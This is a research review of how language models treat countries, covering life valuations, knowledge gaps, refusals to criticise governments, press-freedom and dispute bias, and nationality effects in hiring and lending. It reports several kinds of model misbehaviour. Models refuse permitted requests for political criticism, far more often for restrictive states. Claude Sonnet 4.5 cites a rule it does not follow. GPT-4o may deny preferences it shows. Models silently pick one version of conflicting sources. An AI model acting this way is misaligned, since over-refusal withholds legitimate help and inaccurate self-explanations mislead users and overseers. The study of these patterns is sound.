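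Which places a model prefers also depends on the question. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had models choose between outcomes such as saving different numbers of lives in different countries, and used the choices to estimate how many lives in one country a model treated as equal to a given number in another. GPT-4o valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan, although it might deny any such preference if asked directly. This order is nearly the reverse of the one on Kerche and colleagues' map of where a smaller version of the same model judged people to be smarter. By contrast, when *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) compared cities for a weekend away, GPT and Gemini favoured American cities over European ones, while DeepSeek favoured European ones.

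A model can rank a country low on one question and high on another, so no single ranking measures its overall bias for or against that country. The estimated values of lives also vary with the task. Trhlik and colleagues compared five writing tasks and found that, for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was about 2.5 times the lowest.

### Unequal knowledge of countries

A model that favors neither of two countries may still be much more accurate about one of them. *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics, such as population and unemployment, for about 200 countries. It measured error as the difference between the model's figure and the true one, divided by the larger of the two. If the true population is 10 million and the model answers 8 million, the error is 0.2.

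The average error was 0.32 for North America and 0.46 for Sub-Saharan Africa. It was 0.35 for high-income countries and 0.48 for low-income ones. Part of the gap may reflect easier questions about rich countries rather than better knowledge of them. Nearly everyone there has electricity, for example, so a model can answer 100% for all of them without having learned any country's figure.

Newer models are still much less accurate about some countries than others. In November 2026, *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on the same 100 questions about population and health statistics for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. On the English questions, average accuracy was 50% for the US, 49% for the UK and 20% for Nigeria. The three strongest models scored between 66% and 79% on the American and British questions,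 but no model exceeded 31% on the Nigerian ones in any language.

The researchers also asked every question in Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, to test whether the models didn't know the facts or didn't understand the questions. Switching from English to Yorùbá, the hardest language for the models, lowered scores on Nigerian questions by 9 percentage points, much less than the 30-point gap between countries in English. Letting the models answer in English when the question was in a Nigerian language made almost no difference. Most of the failures therefore happened because the models didn't know the facts.

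The recency of the Nigerian answers may explain some of the gap. For 81 of the 100 Nigerian questions, the answer comes from a single survey whose final report appeared in 2025, and the models got only 8.6% of those questions right. Afolabi and colleagues reject this explanation because the models did no better on the 2006 census, but only three questions concerned that census. The British and American answers are also recent, but both countries publish many such figures every year, so a model that gives last year's figure will often be close enough.

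The gap also depends on the kind of fact. In separate tests covering all 54 African countries, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered 98% of the questions on politics and 96% of those on culture, but only 26% of those on statistics. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that models learn poorly from tables in PDF reports, where most of these statistics appear. But the gap also appears outside such tables. *ListQA* (2026), which asks for lists of facts from Wikipedia, found that models of every family and size tested did worst on Africa and Asia. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found that models' estimates of public opinion were less accurate for countries with lower incomes and less internet access.

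Letting a model look up facts can remove much of this inequality. When Moayeri and colleagues let a model from Cohere search the web, its average error fell from 0.42 to 0.23, and the gap between income groups fell from 0.15 to 0.02. A search cannot correct a model's rating of Nigerians' morality, since there is no official figure to find.

### Telling prejudice from knowledge

A model may rate Germany safer than Brazil because Germany has a far lower murder rate, but no comparable evidence supports rating Germans as more moral. Many questions in the Silicon Gaze study fall between these cases. "Smarter" might mean years of schooling, which differ between countries, or natural ability, for which schooling is poor evidence.

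A better test would ask about the same places using measurable questions, questions with no factual answer, and control questions unrelated to geography. If a model gets infant mortality right everywhere but rates people in poorer places as less moral, missing knowledge cannot explain those ratings. If it systematically overstates crime in African cities, its knowledge is biased. Manvi and colleagues came closest to this design. For forced choices, the test should also reverse the order of the places, vary the writing task and let the model answer that it has no basis for choosing.

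For questions such as safety, researchers could also supply evidence in the prompt. For example, they could describe two towns with the same murder rate, burglary rate and police numbers, say that one is in Switzerland and the other in Ghana, and ask which is safer. Swapping the country names would show whether the answer depends on the name alone. Choosing the Swiss town both times would still not prove bias, because a model might reasonably treat one country's crime figures as more reliable than the other's. Adding that the same independent body collected both sets of figures would largely rule out this explanation.

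Models from 2026 still answer subjective questions about countries when told to choose. Trhlik and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, with prompts that required an answer. All five made choices, and about 80% of choices stayed the same when the order of the countries was reversed. When Kerche and colleagues asked ChatGPT in 2025 for the best country in the world without telling it to pick one, it gave a long reply with several criteria and a list of countries that fit them, all rich. A refusal rate for current models that are free to decline would better reflect everyday use. The FAZE scores are the closest available measure, but they are more than two years old.

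## How models treat governments and national disputes

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board's first study of language models, reports how often ten newer commercial models refused requests for criticism of governments. The Board, an independent body that Meta funds through a trust, rules on disputed posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

### Refusals to criticise governments

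In March 2026 the researchers sent seven kinds of request to models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They chose five jurisdictions that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). Each request targeted a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or the government in general. The researchers sent every request in English from an Australian IP address, repeated each one five times and collected 13,524 responses.

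Two of the requests were for critical material. One mentioned a protest in the jurisdiction and asked for a flyer criticising the target, and the other asked for a satirical limerick. A flyer or limerick without criticism counted as a refusal. A language model sorted the responses, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a sample of 390 responses.

On average, the models refused 14% of these requests for the permissive jurisdictions and 34% for the restrictive ones. Adjusted for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the odds of refusal were an estimated 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions. This estimate is rough because it is based on only ten jurisdictions (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 27).

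The averages also hide large differences between models. The table shows eight of the ten.

| Model | Refused, permissive (%) | Refused, restrictive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 59 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7 | 35 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III, but refused all five against each of Xi Jinping, Saudi Arabia's crown prince and the king of Thailand. Gemini 3 Pro refused every flyer against the king of Cambodia but wrote all five against Turkey's president, although Turkey was one of the restrictive jurisdictions.

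Taiwan was the exception among the permissive jurisdictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four. For Claude Opus 4.1, the figures were 82.5% and 47.5%. Several other rows in the report's table of Taiwan results seem to be mislabeled. If the rows are actually in alphabetical order, which makes them match the totals elsewhere in the report, DeepSeek V3.2 refused 25% of requests about Taiwan and 2.6% of those about the other four.

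### Opinions, and the reasons models gave

Three more requests asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it, and whether the user should support it. The models refused 41% of these requests for both groups of jurisdictions. They refused more than 90% of requests to justify or satirise violence against the authorities, again with little difference between the groups.

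When models did give an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, but also more likely to answer that there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. Much of the second result seems to reflect caution rather than sympathy for repressive governments. Of the 232 responses advising against protest in restrictive jurisdictions, 57% mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% of the 145 such responses for permissive ones.

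DeepSeek's models were different on China. All 60 of V3.2's opinions about Chinese authorities were favourable, as were 84% of R1's 56. Only 2% of R1's opinions about Turkey's authorities were favourable, so its answers do not favour restrictive governments in general.

Models that refused to write a flyer or poem often gave a reason. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which make insulting the monarchy a crime. Others mentioned danger to the user or a rule against criticising political leaders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a flyer against Turkey's president with the explanation "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but it wrote one against Trump, so it was not following the rule it stated. The Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is not reliable evidence of the cause.

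### Possible causes of the refusals

There are at least four plausible explanations:

- **Training text.** Articles about criticism of the Thai king often mention prison sentences, so a model may learn to treat such criticism as forbidden.
- **Safety training.** Developers teach models to avoid harm and controversy, and a model may apply that lesson more strongly to some countries.
- **Deliberate limits.** A company may restrict criticism of certain governments because of legal risk or official pressure.
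- **Concern for the user.** A model may refuse because someone who hands out the flyer could go to prison.

All four explanations predict that a model will refuse to mock the king of Thailand, so counting refusals can't show which is right. More than one could also be right, since safety training may be what makes a model account for risks to the user.

Google's two models probably share much of their training text, yet one refused nothing and the other had a refusal gap of 29 percentage points, which suggests that later training or product decisions matter. Local speech laws can't explain the results for Taiwan, which doesn't actively enforce any law of this kind. More likely, models treat anything close to the dispute with Beijing as sensitive.

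It is hard to tell whether concern for the user explains the refusals, because the flyer request placed the protest in the restrictive jurisdiction itself. The models probably had no information that the requests came from Australia, since cloud services don't normally pass a user's internet address to the model. A model could reasonably have inferred that the user was in Bangkok. The Oversight Board argues that its findings could apply to someone in Brisbane protesting against events in China, but none of its prompts described such a person. The limerick request mentioned no protest, and most models refused it less often than the flyer request.

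Researchers could separate some of these causes by changing the prompt. If refusals disappeared when the user said that the protest was in Brisbane, concern for the user would be the likely explanation. If refusals continued for an invented country whose laws the prompt described, the model would be reacting to the laws rather than to a particular government. Deliberate limits are harder to detect from outside, which is one reason the Board wants companies to disclose how they respond to government requests. The Board can't force them to, because it issues binding recommendations only to Meta, according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* (2026).

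The initial press coverage included no company's explanation. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) story, reports that AP had asked several AI companies for their responses. A fuller version, AP's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026), adds that Anthropic and OpenAI did not respond to questions about Waight and colleagues' separate study of state media.

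### Press-freedom ratings of 180 countries

Models that avoid criticising repressive governments might be expected to rate them too kindly. In *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025) gave six models the 117 questions that Reporters Without Borders puts to experts for its World Press Freedom Index. They asked the questions about 180 countries and turned the answers into scores out of 100, where a higher score means a freer press.

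The models rated most countries as less free than the experts did. GPT-4 scored 97% of countries too low, and DeepSeek, which was closest to the experts, did so for 71%. The average shortfall ranged from about 6 points for DeepSeek to 17 for GPT-4. In every model, it was larger for countries with a freer press.

Loaiza and colleagues attribute this to the training text. Journalists in free countries write at length about threats to press freedom at home, while censors elsewhere suppress such reports. This explanation is plausible, but random error would produce part of the same pattern. A model that picked answers at random would score every country near the middle of the scale, which is too low for Norway and too high for North Korea. But random error can't explain why the scores are too low overall.

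The ratings are compatible with the refusals because a model can score free countries too harshly and still rank them above unfree ones. On the line that the researchers fitted to Gemini 1.5's scores, a country that the experts rate at 90 gets about 62, and one that they rate at 30 gets about 22. The free country loses 28 points and the unfree one 8, which still leaves the free country about 40 points ahead. The tasks also differ, since a model's answers to a questionnaire about Saudi Arabia depend mainly on what it has learned about the country, while its response to a request for a protest flyer to use there also depends on what it has been trained to refuse. However, the two studies used different generations of models, and nobody has given both tasks to the same models.

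### Do models favour their developers' countries?

Loaiza and colleagues also tested for home bias, a model's tendency to rate its developer's country more generously than others. If a model scores countries 16 points too low on average but its developer's country only 7 points too low, its home bias is 9. DeepSeek's bias towards China was 11.5 points and Qwen's was 9.2. Gemini's bias towards the United States was 9.5 points and GPT-4's was 8.1. Falcon, from the United Arab Emirates, had a home bias of only 1.9. The paper is inconsistent about whether France's Mistral had a small positive bias or a negative one.

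This calculation compares the home country with the average country, so it doesn't account for the models' tendency to be less harsh on countries with low scores. China scored about 23 in the 2024 index. Qwen's fitted line predicts that any country with that score will be treated about 12 points more generously than average, which is more than Qwen's entire home bias. The same correction for DeepSeek is about 6 points, which leaves roughly half of its bias. The American models' bias would grow slightly, because the United States scores above average.

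*Do language models favor their home countries?* (Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*, 2025) found a similar difference between DeepSeek and three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Grok and Mistral, when it had them rate six leaders from 1 to 5 on four policy areas. DeepSeek rated Xi higher than the other models did, and higher still in simplified Chinese. But it consistently rated Emmanuel Macron above him, and of the countries and organisations in the audit, it gave its highest ratings to Taiwan and Japan. Mistral did not rate Macron higher than the other models did. Grok rated Volodymyr Zelenskyy very positively, contrary to the views that Elon Musk, the owner of Grok's developer xAI, was expressing at the time.

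DeepSeek rated Xi more favourably than other models did, but not more favourably than it rated other leaders. When it rated Xi, its visible reasoning mentioned avoiding "sensitive topics" such as Taiwan and Xinjiang. This may reflect deliberate limits, although visible reasoning is not a reliable record of what caused an answer. Favourability can affect factual answers too. DeepSeek and GPT agreed more often with flattering falsehoods about leaders they rated more favourably.

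Historical disputes give even less support to the idea that models simply side with their home country. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) paired neutral descriptions of 109 events, such as the First Opium War, with the viewpoints of two countries from among Britain, China, the Soviet Union and the United States. Each model could choose either viewpoint, call both equally correct or reject both. GPT-4o-mini chose the American view over the Chinese one 81% of the time. GigaChat-Max, a Russian model, chose the American view 71% of the time against China's and 64% against the Soviet Union's. Qwen, a Chinese model, most often called the American and Chinese views equally correct, but when it chose between them, it chose the American view slightly more often.

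The models may have favored the American accounts for their wording rather than because they were American, since those prompts did not label the viewpoints by country. The researchers had used other language models to draft some of the viewpoints, which could have made one side's case more persuasive. When they added correct labels, GigaChat's choice of the American view over the Chinese one fell from 71% to 14%, and it mostly called the two equally correct. When they swapped the labels, Qwen and Llama 4 Maverick rejected both views in most cases. Asking the models to avoid bias and stereotypes had little effect.

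### A benchmark with explicit baselines

Salnikov and colleagues could show that a model preferred the American account, but not that this preference was wrong. In some disputes one side's version may be more accurate, so an even split is not obviously the right result. Choi, Choi and Jang tried to solve this problem in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (October 2026) by stating what an unbiased model would do in each test.

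One study measures bias relative to the world as it is rather than an ideal one, because countries behave differently and a model that treated them as identical would be inaccurate. It uses 722 records of the UN Security Council, whose five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can each veto a resolution. The models tested were GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, a small Mistral model and Qwen3 30B.

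| Task for the model | Unbiased baseline | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Vote as a given country on 66 drafts that failed | The country's real votes | All models made the three Western members more supportive than they were |
| Name the less cooperative or less responsible of two countries | A ranking calculated from votes | All models judged China more harshly than the baseline on six of eight Council functions |
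| Rank the five as contributors or "worst actors" on a topic | A ranking calculated from votes | All models placed China too low, and the US too high, on at least six of seven topics |
| Guess who vetoed a resolution that in reality passed | Nobody, since nobody vetoed it | Three models mostly blamed Russia, and GPT-4o-mini mostly blamed the US |
| Write neutral headlines about a failed draft | Headlines as close to friendly examples as to hostile ones | Slightly hostile to Russia and slightly friendly to France |

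Choi and colleagues conclude that models lean against China and Russia and towards the Western members. The strength of this conclusion depends on the baseline, and real votes are the firmest one. In that test, a model gained a point for predicting a vote in favour of a draft when the country had voted against it, lost a point for the reverse, and gained or lost half a point for errors involving abstentions. The models scored between 16 and 24.5 for the United States, so they clearly overstated its support. GPT-4o-mini scored −30 for both China and Russia, but the other three models slightly overstated China's support and were close to neutral on Russia. The models also tended to overstate support among ten elected members, such as Japan and Ghana, so part of the result reflects a general tendency to predict "yes".

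The calculated rankings are much easier to dispute. A country gets half a point for voting in favour of a failed draft, zero for abstaining and minus one for voting against, with adjustments if it proposed the draft. By this measure, China ranks first of the five on human rights. A model that ranks China lower because of its record at home counts as biased against it, although the baseline does not measure that record.

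The veto test has a different problem, which is that its prompt includes a false premise. No permanent member vetoed these resolutions, but the model is told that one did and asked which was most likely. Russia or the United States comes last in every one of the benchmark's vote-based rankings, so a model reasoning from the record would often blame one of them. Spreading the blame equally would fit an ideal-world baseline better than the real-world one the researchers chose. Still, because they publish the baselines, readers can make these objections precisely and recalculate the results with a different standard.

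### Disputed territory in different languages

A model's position on a national dispute can change with the language of the question. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked 17 models about Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English, and found that 15 took inconsistent positions. Only GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 had perfect scores in both languages. Several Western models scored worse in Chinese, as one would expect if Chinese-language training text favours Beijing's position. A model can also repeat one side's position in both languages, as Qwen3 Max did when it scored 0 out of 10 in each.

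A model's answers do not always favor the country whose language it is answering in. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) covered four East Asian disputes, including those over the islands that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima, and the islands that Japanese call Senkaku and Chinese call Diaoyu. Questions in Korean often produced answers that agreed with Korea's position, but questions in Japanese rarely produced answers that agreed with Japan's, and many were neutral or closer to Korea's.

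The widest comparison concerns Russia's war against Ukraine. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how far they agreed with 20 statements in 112 languages. The statements came in pairs. One pair set Russia's historical ties to Crimea against Ukraine's internationally recognised borders as a basis for claiming the peninsula. For each language, the score was

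balance = average agreement with the pro-Russian statements − average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones

so a negative balance means that a model leaned towards Ukraine. Averaged over the three models, every language had a negative balance, but the size varied greatly: −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian, −43 in Mandarin and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Leaving out any one pair, including the one about Crimea, hardly changed the order of countries.

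Chupilkin then gave each country the average balance of its official languages. Countries whose languages produced a weaker lean towards Ukraine tended to view Russia more favourably in opinion polls (r = 0.57 across 35 countries) and to have given less aid to Ukraine relative to the size of their economies (r = −0.71 across 41 donors). The link with UN votes was weaker, at 0.38. Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda in many languages may have entered the training text, but did not trace any propaganda to that text.

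Limited skill in some languages could produce part of the pattern. A model that understands Sango poorly may give both sides middling scores, which moves the balance towards zero and so looks like a shift towards Russia. This explanation is weaker for Russian and Mandarin, which models handle well, and it accounts for little of the difference between Ukrainian and Swedish.

### Which version a model believes when sources conflict

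Chatbots increasingly answer from documents they retrieve, and documents in different languages may disagree. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, tested this with collections of news articles in pairs of languages drawn from Chinese, English, German, Russian and Turkish. They planted contradictory statements in two articles, such as different names for the original singer of an invented band, and asked 12 models about the disputed fact. They then swapped the languages of the two articles. If a model gave the German article's answer both times, for example, its answer depended on the language.

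The models almost never mentioned the contradiction. When given about 1,000 words of articles, GPT-5.2 gave a single name in all 2,400 trials. The prompt asked for only the full name, which discouraged comment, but the models still failed to mention most contradictions when the researchers removed that instruction. The researchers used the lowest reasoning settings, so models that reason for longer might do better.

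Models from both Western and Chinese developers tended to reject the Russian version. They had no comparable difficulty finding facts in collections entirely in Russian, so poor comprehension does not explain this preference. In the longest collections, of about 25,000 words, they also tended to prefer the Chinese version. The amount of training text does not explain both preferences, since models often preferred Turkish to English. The alphabet does not explain both either, since Chinese also uses a non-Latin script.

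Östling and Kurfalı estimate that language decided the answer in at most 10% of cases, but their counts imply a much larger share for some languages. Each pair of languages had 120 comparisons, from four questions, six combinations of names and five prompt languages. In the long collections, language decided 97 of GPT-5 mini's 120 comparisons between English and Russian, favoring English in 93 of them. This was the highest count for any model and pair. For their estimate, the researchers seem to have divided by the 1,200 comparisons for all ten language pairs together.

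Many models also preferred the version in the language of the question. GPT-5 nano rarely chose the Russian version unless the question was in Russian. If this also happens with political sources, a Russian speaker and an English speaker could give a chatbot the same conflicting reports about Crimea and each receive the version written in their own language, with no sign that the other exists. However, the planted facts were about bands and businesses, and nobody has yet run this test with rival accounts of a territorial dispute.

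## How models treat people according to where they come from

A model's associations with a place can affect people from there, both applicants it assesses for an employer or bank and users who ask it questions. Researchers test the two cases separately.

### From paired decisions to a gap and a ratio

Researchers use paired tests to study how models make decisions about applicants. Suppose they send a model 200 CVs twice each, once with Norwegian citizenship and once with Pakistani citizenship. The results in this table are invented.

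| | Shortlisted as Pakistani | Rejected as Pakistani |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted as Norwegian | 70 | 30 |
| Rejected as Norwegian | 6 | 94 |

The model shortlists 100 of the 200 Norwegian versions (50%) and 76 of the Pakistani ones (38%). The gap is 12 percentage points, and the ratio is 38 / 50 = 0.76. The model would fail the four-fifths rule, under which American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination.

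The same gap can give a very different ratio. If the model shortlisted 92% of Norwegians and 80% of Pakistanis, the ratio would be 0.87, which passes, even though the model would reject Pakistanis two and a half times as often as Norwegians. The denominator matters too. The rule normally uses the rate of the most successful group, but *MASCA* (2025), which describes a loan-assessment system built from several models, divided a 52.5% approval rate for Asian applicants by the 60% in its reference data and got 0.875.

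The table also shows that the decision changed for 36 CVs, or 18%. This is more than the gap because six changes favoured the Pakistani version, partly offsetting the 30 that went against it. Some changes may be random, and sending the same version twice would show how many. But random changes would split about evenly, so a split of 30 to 6 is strong evidence that citizenship mattered.

### Ratings and choices for China's 34 regions

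*Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (Di, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings and choices from six models for 34 provincial-level regions, including Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. Comparing the two can show whether, as one would expect, a model that rates people from a region as less intelligent also rejects them more often. The models first rated each region's residents from 1 to 5 on eight traits, four about warmth and four about competence. They then chose between two people from different regions in nine tasks about education, work and social life. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and scored each region by the share of comparisons its candidate won.

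In 20 of the 54 combinations of model and task, one region won every comparison and another won none. For low-status jobs such as cleaner or courier, all six models chose the person from Henan, a populous inland province, at least 97% of the time.

However, in the work tasks the model guesses which of two people is more likely to have a certain job, rather than choosing whom to hire. The prompt gives only their regions, which are real evidence for such a guess. The education and social tasks are better tests because their prompts state that the candidates are identical in every other relevant way.

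Both competence ratings and choices favoured richer regions. Across the 31 mainland regions, the average rank correlation with regional GDP was 0.81 for competence ratings, 0.76 for choices about work, 0.61 for choices about education and 0.56 for choices about social life. For warmth ratings it was −0.33.

Models whose ratings varied little between regions did not necessarily make even-handed choices. Claude Sonnet 5's ratings varied least, but its choices were among the most lopsided, while GLM-5.2 had the most varied ratings and the least lopsided choices. The table shows correlations between ratings and choices across regions, calculated from the published scores. The first column compares intelligence ratings with choices of which graduate applicant had more research potential, and the second compares trustworthiness ratings with choices of which person was more trustworthy. With 34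 regions, correlations between about −0.34 and 0.34 could easily be due to chance.

| Model | Intelligence and research potential | Trustworthiness and trust |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.89 | −0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.70 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.50 |

Intelligence ratings therefore predict academic choices fairly well in every model except GLM-5.2. That model gave people from Qinghai and Tibet its lowest intelligence ratings, yet chose applicants from those regions most often. The two results may be consistent, since someone who earned the same grades with fewer advantages may well have more potential.

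For most of the models, trustworthiness ratings are a poor guide to which person they choose as more trustworthy. GPT-5.4 gave people from Beijing its joint-lowest trustworthiness rating, but chose the person from Beijing as more trustworthy in 97% of comparisons, a higher share than for any other region. The social choices have an average correlation of 0.72 with regional income, which seems to matter more than the matching stereotype. An audit that only collects ratings could miss this pattern in the choices.

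Models also stereotype groups within a country on grounds other than home province. Burke's report for the broadcaster DW, *AI chatbots are 'alarmingly' biased against dialect speakers* (2025), describes research in which models stereotyped dialect speakers in nearly all tests. *WarBias* (2026) tested models for stereotypes about people displaced within Ukraine and found that the results can depend on the prompt's language. Llama 3.1 8B preferred the stereotype 36% of the time in Ukrainian and 69% in English.

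### Stockholm, Naples and a nonsense word

*Never tell an AI you're from Naples* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) describes a similar test on European cities, run for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making. Kayser-Bril made four open-weight models (Google's Gemma 3, France's Mistral and Lucie, and Poland's PLLuM) choose which of two cities has more intelligent people, and scored the answers following Kerche and colleagues' method. All four models put Stockholm and Vienna at or near the top, and Sofia, Marseille and Naples at the bottom. The correlations between their rankings ranged from 0.47 to 0.77. The French models did not favour Paris, nor did the Polish one favour Warsaw.

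Kayser-Bril also asked for the "most stupid" cities, which should have reversed the order. Gemma 3 was the only model whose two rankings were negatively correlated. Lucie and PLLuM seemed to put Stockholm or Vienna at the top of almost any list, and all four models ranked cities on a made-up adjective. So for at least two of the models, the ranking probably reflects a general tendency to rank certain city names highly more than an association between those cities and intelligence.

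The article suggests that such associations could affect CV screening. This is plausible, but the test included no CVs. The Chinese results are a reason for caution, since ratings predicted only some choices.

### Nationality in hiring, lending and migration

When an application contains real evidence, the effect of nationality is often small. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had 18 models rate applicants for a loan, a job interview and a flat from 0 to 100. The applicants' finances or work records were identical, but their gender, race, age, education and citizenship varied. Citizenship of a "non-Western" rather than a "Western" country changed the average rating by −0.61 points for the loan, +0.20 for the interview and −0.03 for the flat. Only the interview effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. Having a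 degree added 1.2 to 2.1 points.

The direction of the citizenship effect varied between models, so these averages could hide larger effects in individual models. "Non-Western" is also vague, and a model might treat a Japanese applicant quite differently from a Nigerian one. In hiring, the average rating was 94.7 out of 100, which left little room for one applicant to score much higher than another.

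Studies that signal origin through names or other details have also found little consistent effect. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) used 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, each version signalling a gender and one of six ethnic groups, including Arab and Asian. All five models, mostly older ones such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, but differences between ethnic groups were less consistent across models. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested each CV with 80 different Indian names and found no overall effect on scores, although some combinations of model and job showed differences.

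The way researchers ask a model for a decision can make it look biased. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 CVs for jobs in Sydney that differed only in a final section on interests and community activities, which hinted at an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, or at none. When nine open-weight models had to choose between two CVs, they overwhelmingly chose whichever came first, and the selection ratio relative to Anglo candidates was 0.39, low enough to look like severe discrimination. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared one at least 94% of the time. When models scored CVs one at a time, any shared difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100.

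Even when CVs had no names and declared the same languages, the models still identified the intended background 76% of the time on average. Removing names from CVs therefore doesn't prevent a model from identifying a candidate's origin, although a model that does so won't necessarily penalise the candidate for it.

Models forced to choose between people can also favour those from poorer countries. AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, had models play a professor who receives requests for an article, a dataset or a CV. In a pilot, every model approved every individual request. When only one of two people could have the resource, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the person from the Global South, mainly when that person's country was poor. Two small models, from Google and Meta, favoured the Global North regardless of income. Helping the person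 with less access may be reasonable when sharing a paywalled article, but the same preference would be hard to defend when deciding mortgage applications.

The largest recent difference is in lending. *MortarBench* (2026) inserted deposits into mortgage applicants' bank statements and asked seven models which deposits, if any, could be of foreign origin. The only clue was the sender's name. The models flagged 15.7% of deposits from people or companies with English names and 74.0% of those with non-English names. Gemini, DeepSeek, Kimi and Claude flagged all 120 deposits with Arabic, Hindi or Chinese names. Asking which deposits "could be" foreign encourages models to flag them, but the models did so unequally. If a lender then demanded extra paperwork for each flagged deposit, an American whose family has Arabic names would face delays that other Americans would not, and a test that measured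 only final approvals would not detect those delays.

Interviews are harder to test for bias because people in different countries do not give identical answers. *Invisible Filters* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave anonymised transcripts from Indian interviewees lower hireability scores than those from British interviewees. Across the affected measures, median scores were about 2 to 2.75 for the Indian group and 2.75 to 3.25 for the British group. The models may have penalised Indian ways of speaking, but the two groups may also have differed in how well they answered. Scoring the same answers rewritten in both styles would separate these explanations.

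Evidence on migration is older. Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between pairs of fictional immigrants to the United States 10,000 times. Employment plans mattered most, as they did for human participants in the original experiment, and some countries of origin had no statistically significant effect. But in interviews, the models produced stereotypes about nationalities. A model's statements about a group can differ from its choices, as in the Chinese study.

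### How a user's location reaches a model

A chatbot can learn where a user is from in several ways. The company may put the location in the system prompt or in a profile attached to the user's message. Users may also state their country, mention a local shop or write in a language that few other countries use. Their names can also be clues. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) notes that the user's name is the most common item in ChatGPT's stored memories.

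Pawar and colleagues measured the effect of 900 first names from 30 countries on requests for suggestions about food, clothing and traditions. For each country, the score is

name effect = share of answers tied to that country's culture when the user has a name from there − the same share when the user gives no name

If a Korean name raised the Korean share of a model's suggestions from 5% to 50%, its effect would be 0.45. Korean and Russian names had effects of about 0.4 to 0.5 in a Llama 3 model. Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names had little effect, and in some models they reduced suggestions from those countries. A Korean name is weak evidence of what someone who grew up in Toronto wants for dinner, but users with such names would get narrower suggestions than users called Liam.

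The language of a prompt can change a model's advice as well as its knowledge. *Assessing Agentic Large Language Models in Multilingual National Bias* (2025) found that models rated the same university or city differently when prompted in different languages.

### Locations that appear in unrelated answers

Companies give models a user's location so that answers about weather or law fit that place. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) tested how this affects requests unrelated to location, such as writing a metaphor about time. They combined 100 such requests with each of 193 countries and counted how often five models mentioned the user's country or something closely linked to it. They put the location in a short profile before the request, in the system prompt, or in both.

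Without a location, the models mentioned the country in no more than 0.04% of answers. With a location, the rate ranged from 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the system prompt alone to 31.7% for Llama 3.1 8B with both the system prompt and the profile. Claude's rate was 16.0% with the profile alone, so where a company puts the location greatly affects the result. These percentages are more informative than the 793-fold increase the paper reports for Llama, which is unstable because the baseline was only eight answers out of 19,300.

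Part of the increase probably comes from the wording of the system prompt, which gave the user's country and then an instruction to "avoid being generic". Mentioning the country is an obvious way to follow that instruction when nothing else is given about the user. But the effect also appeared with the profile, which contained no such instruction.

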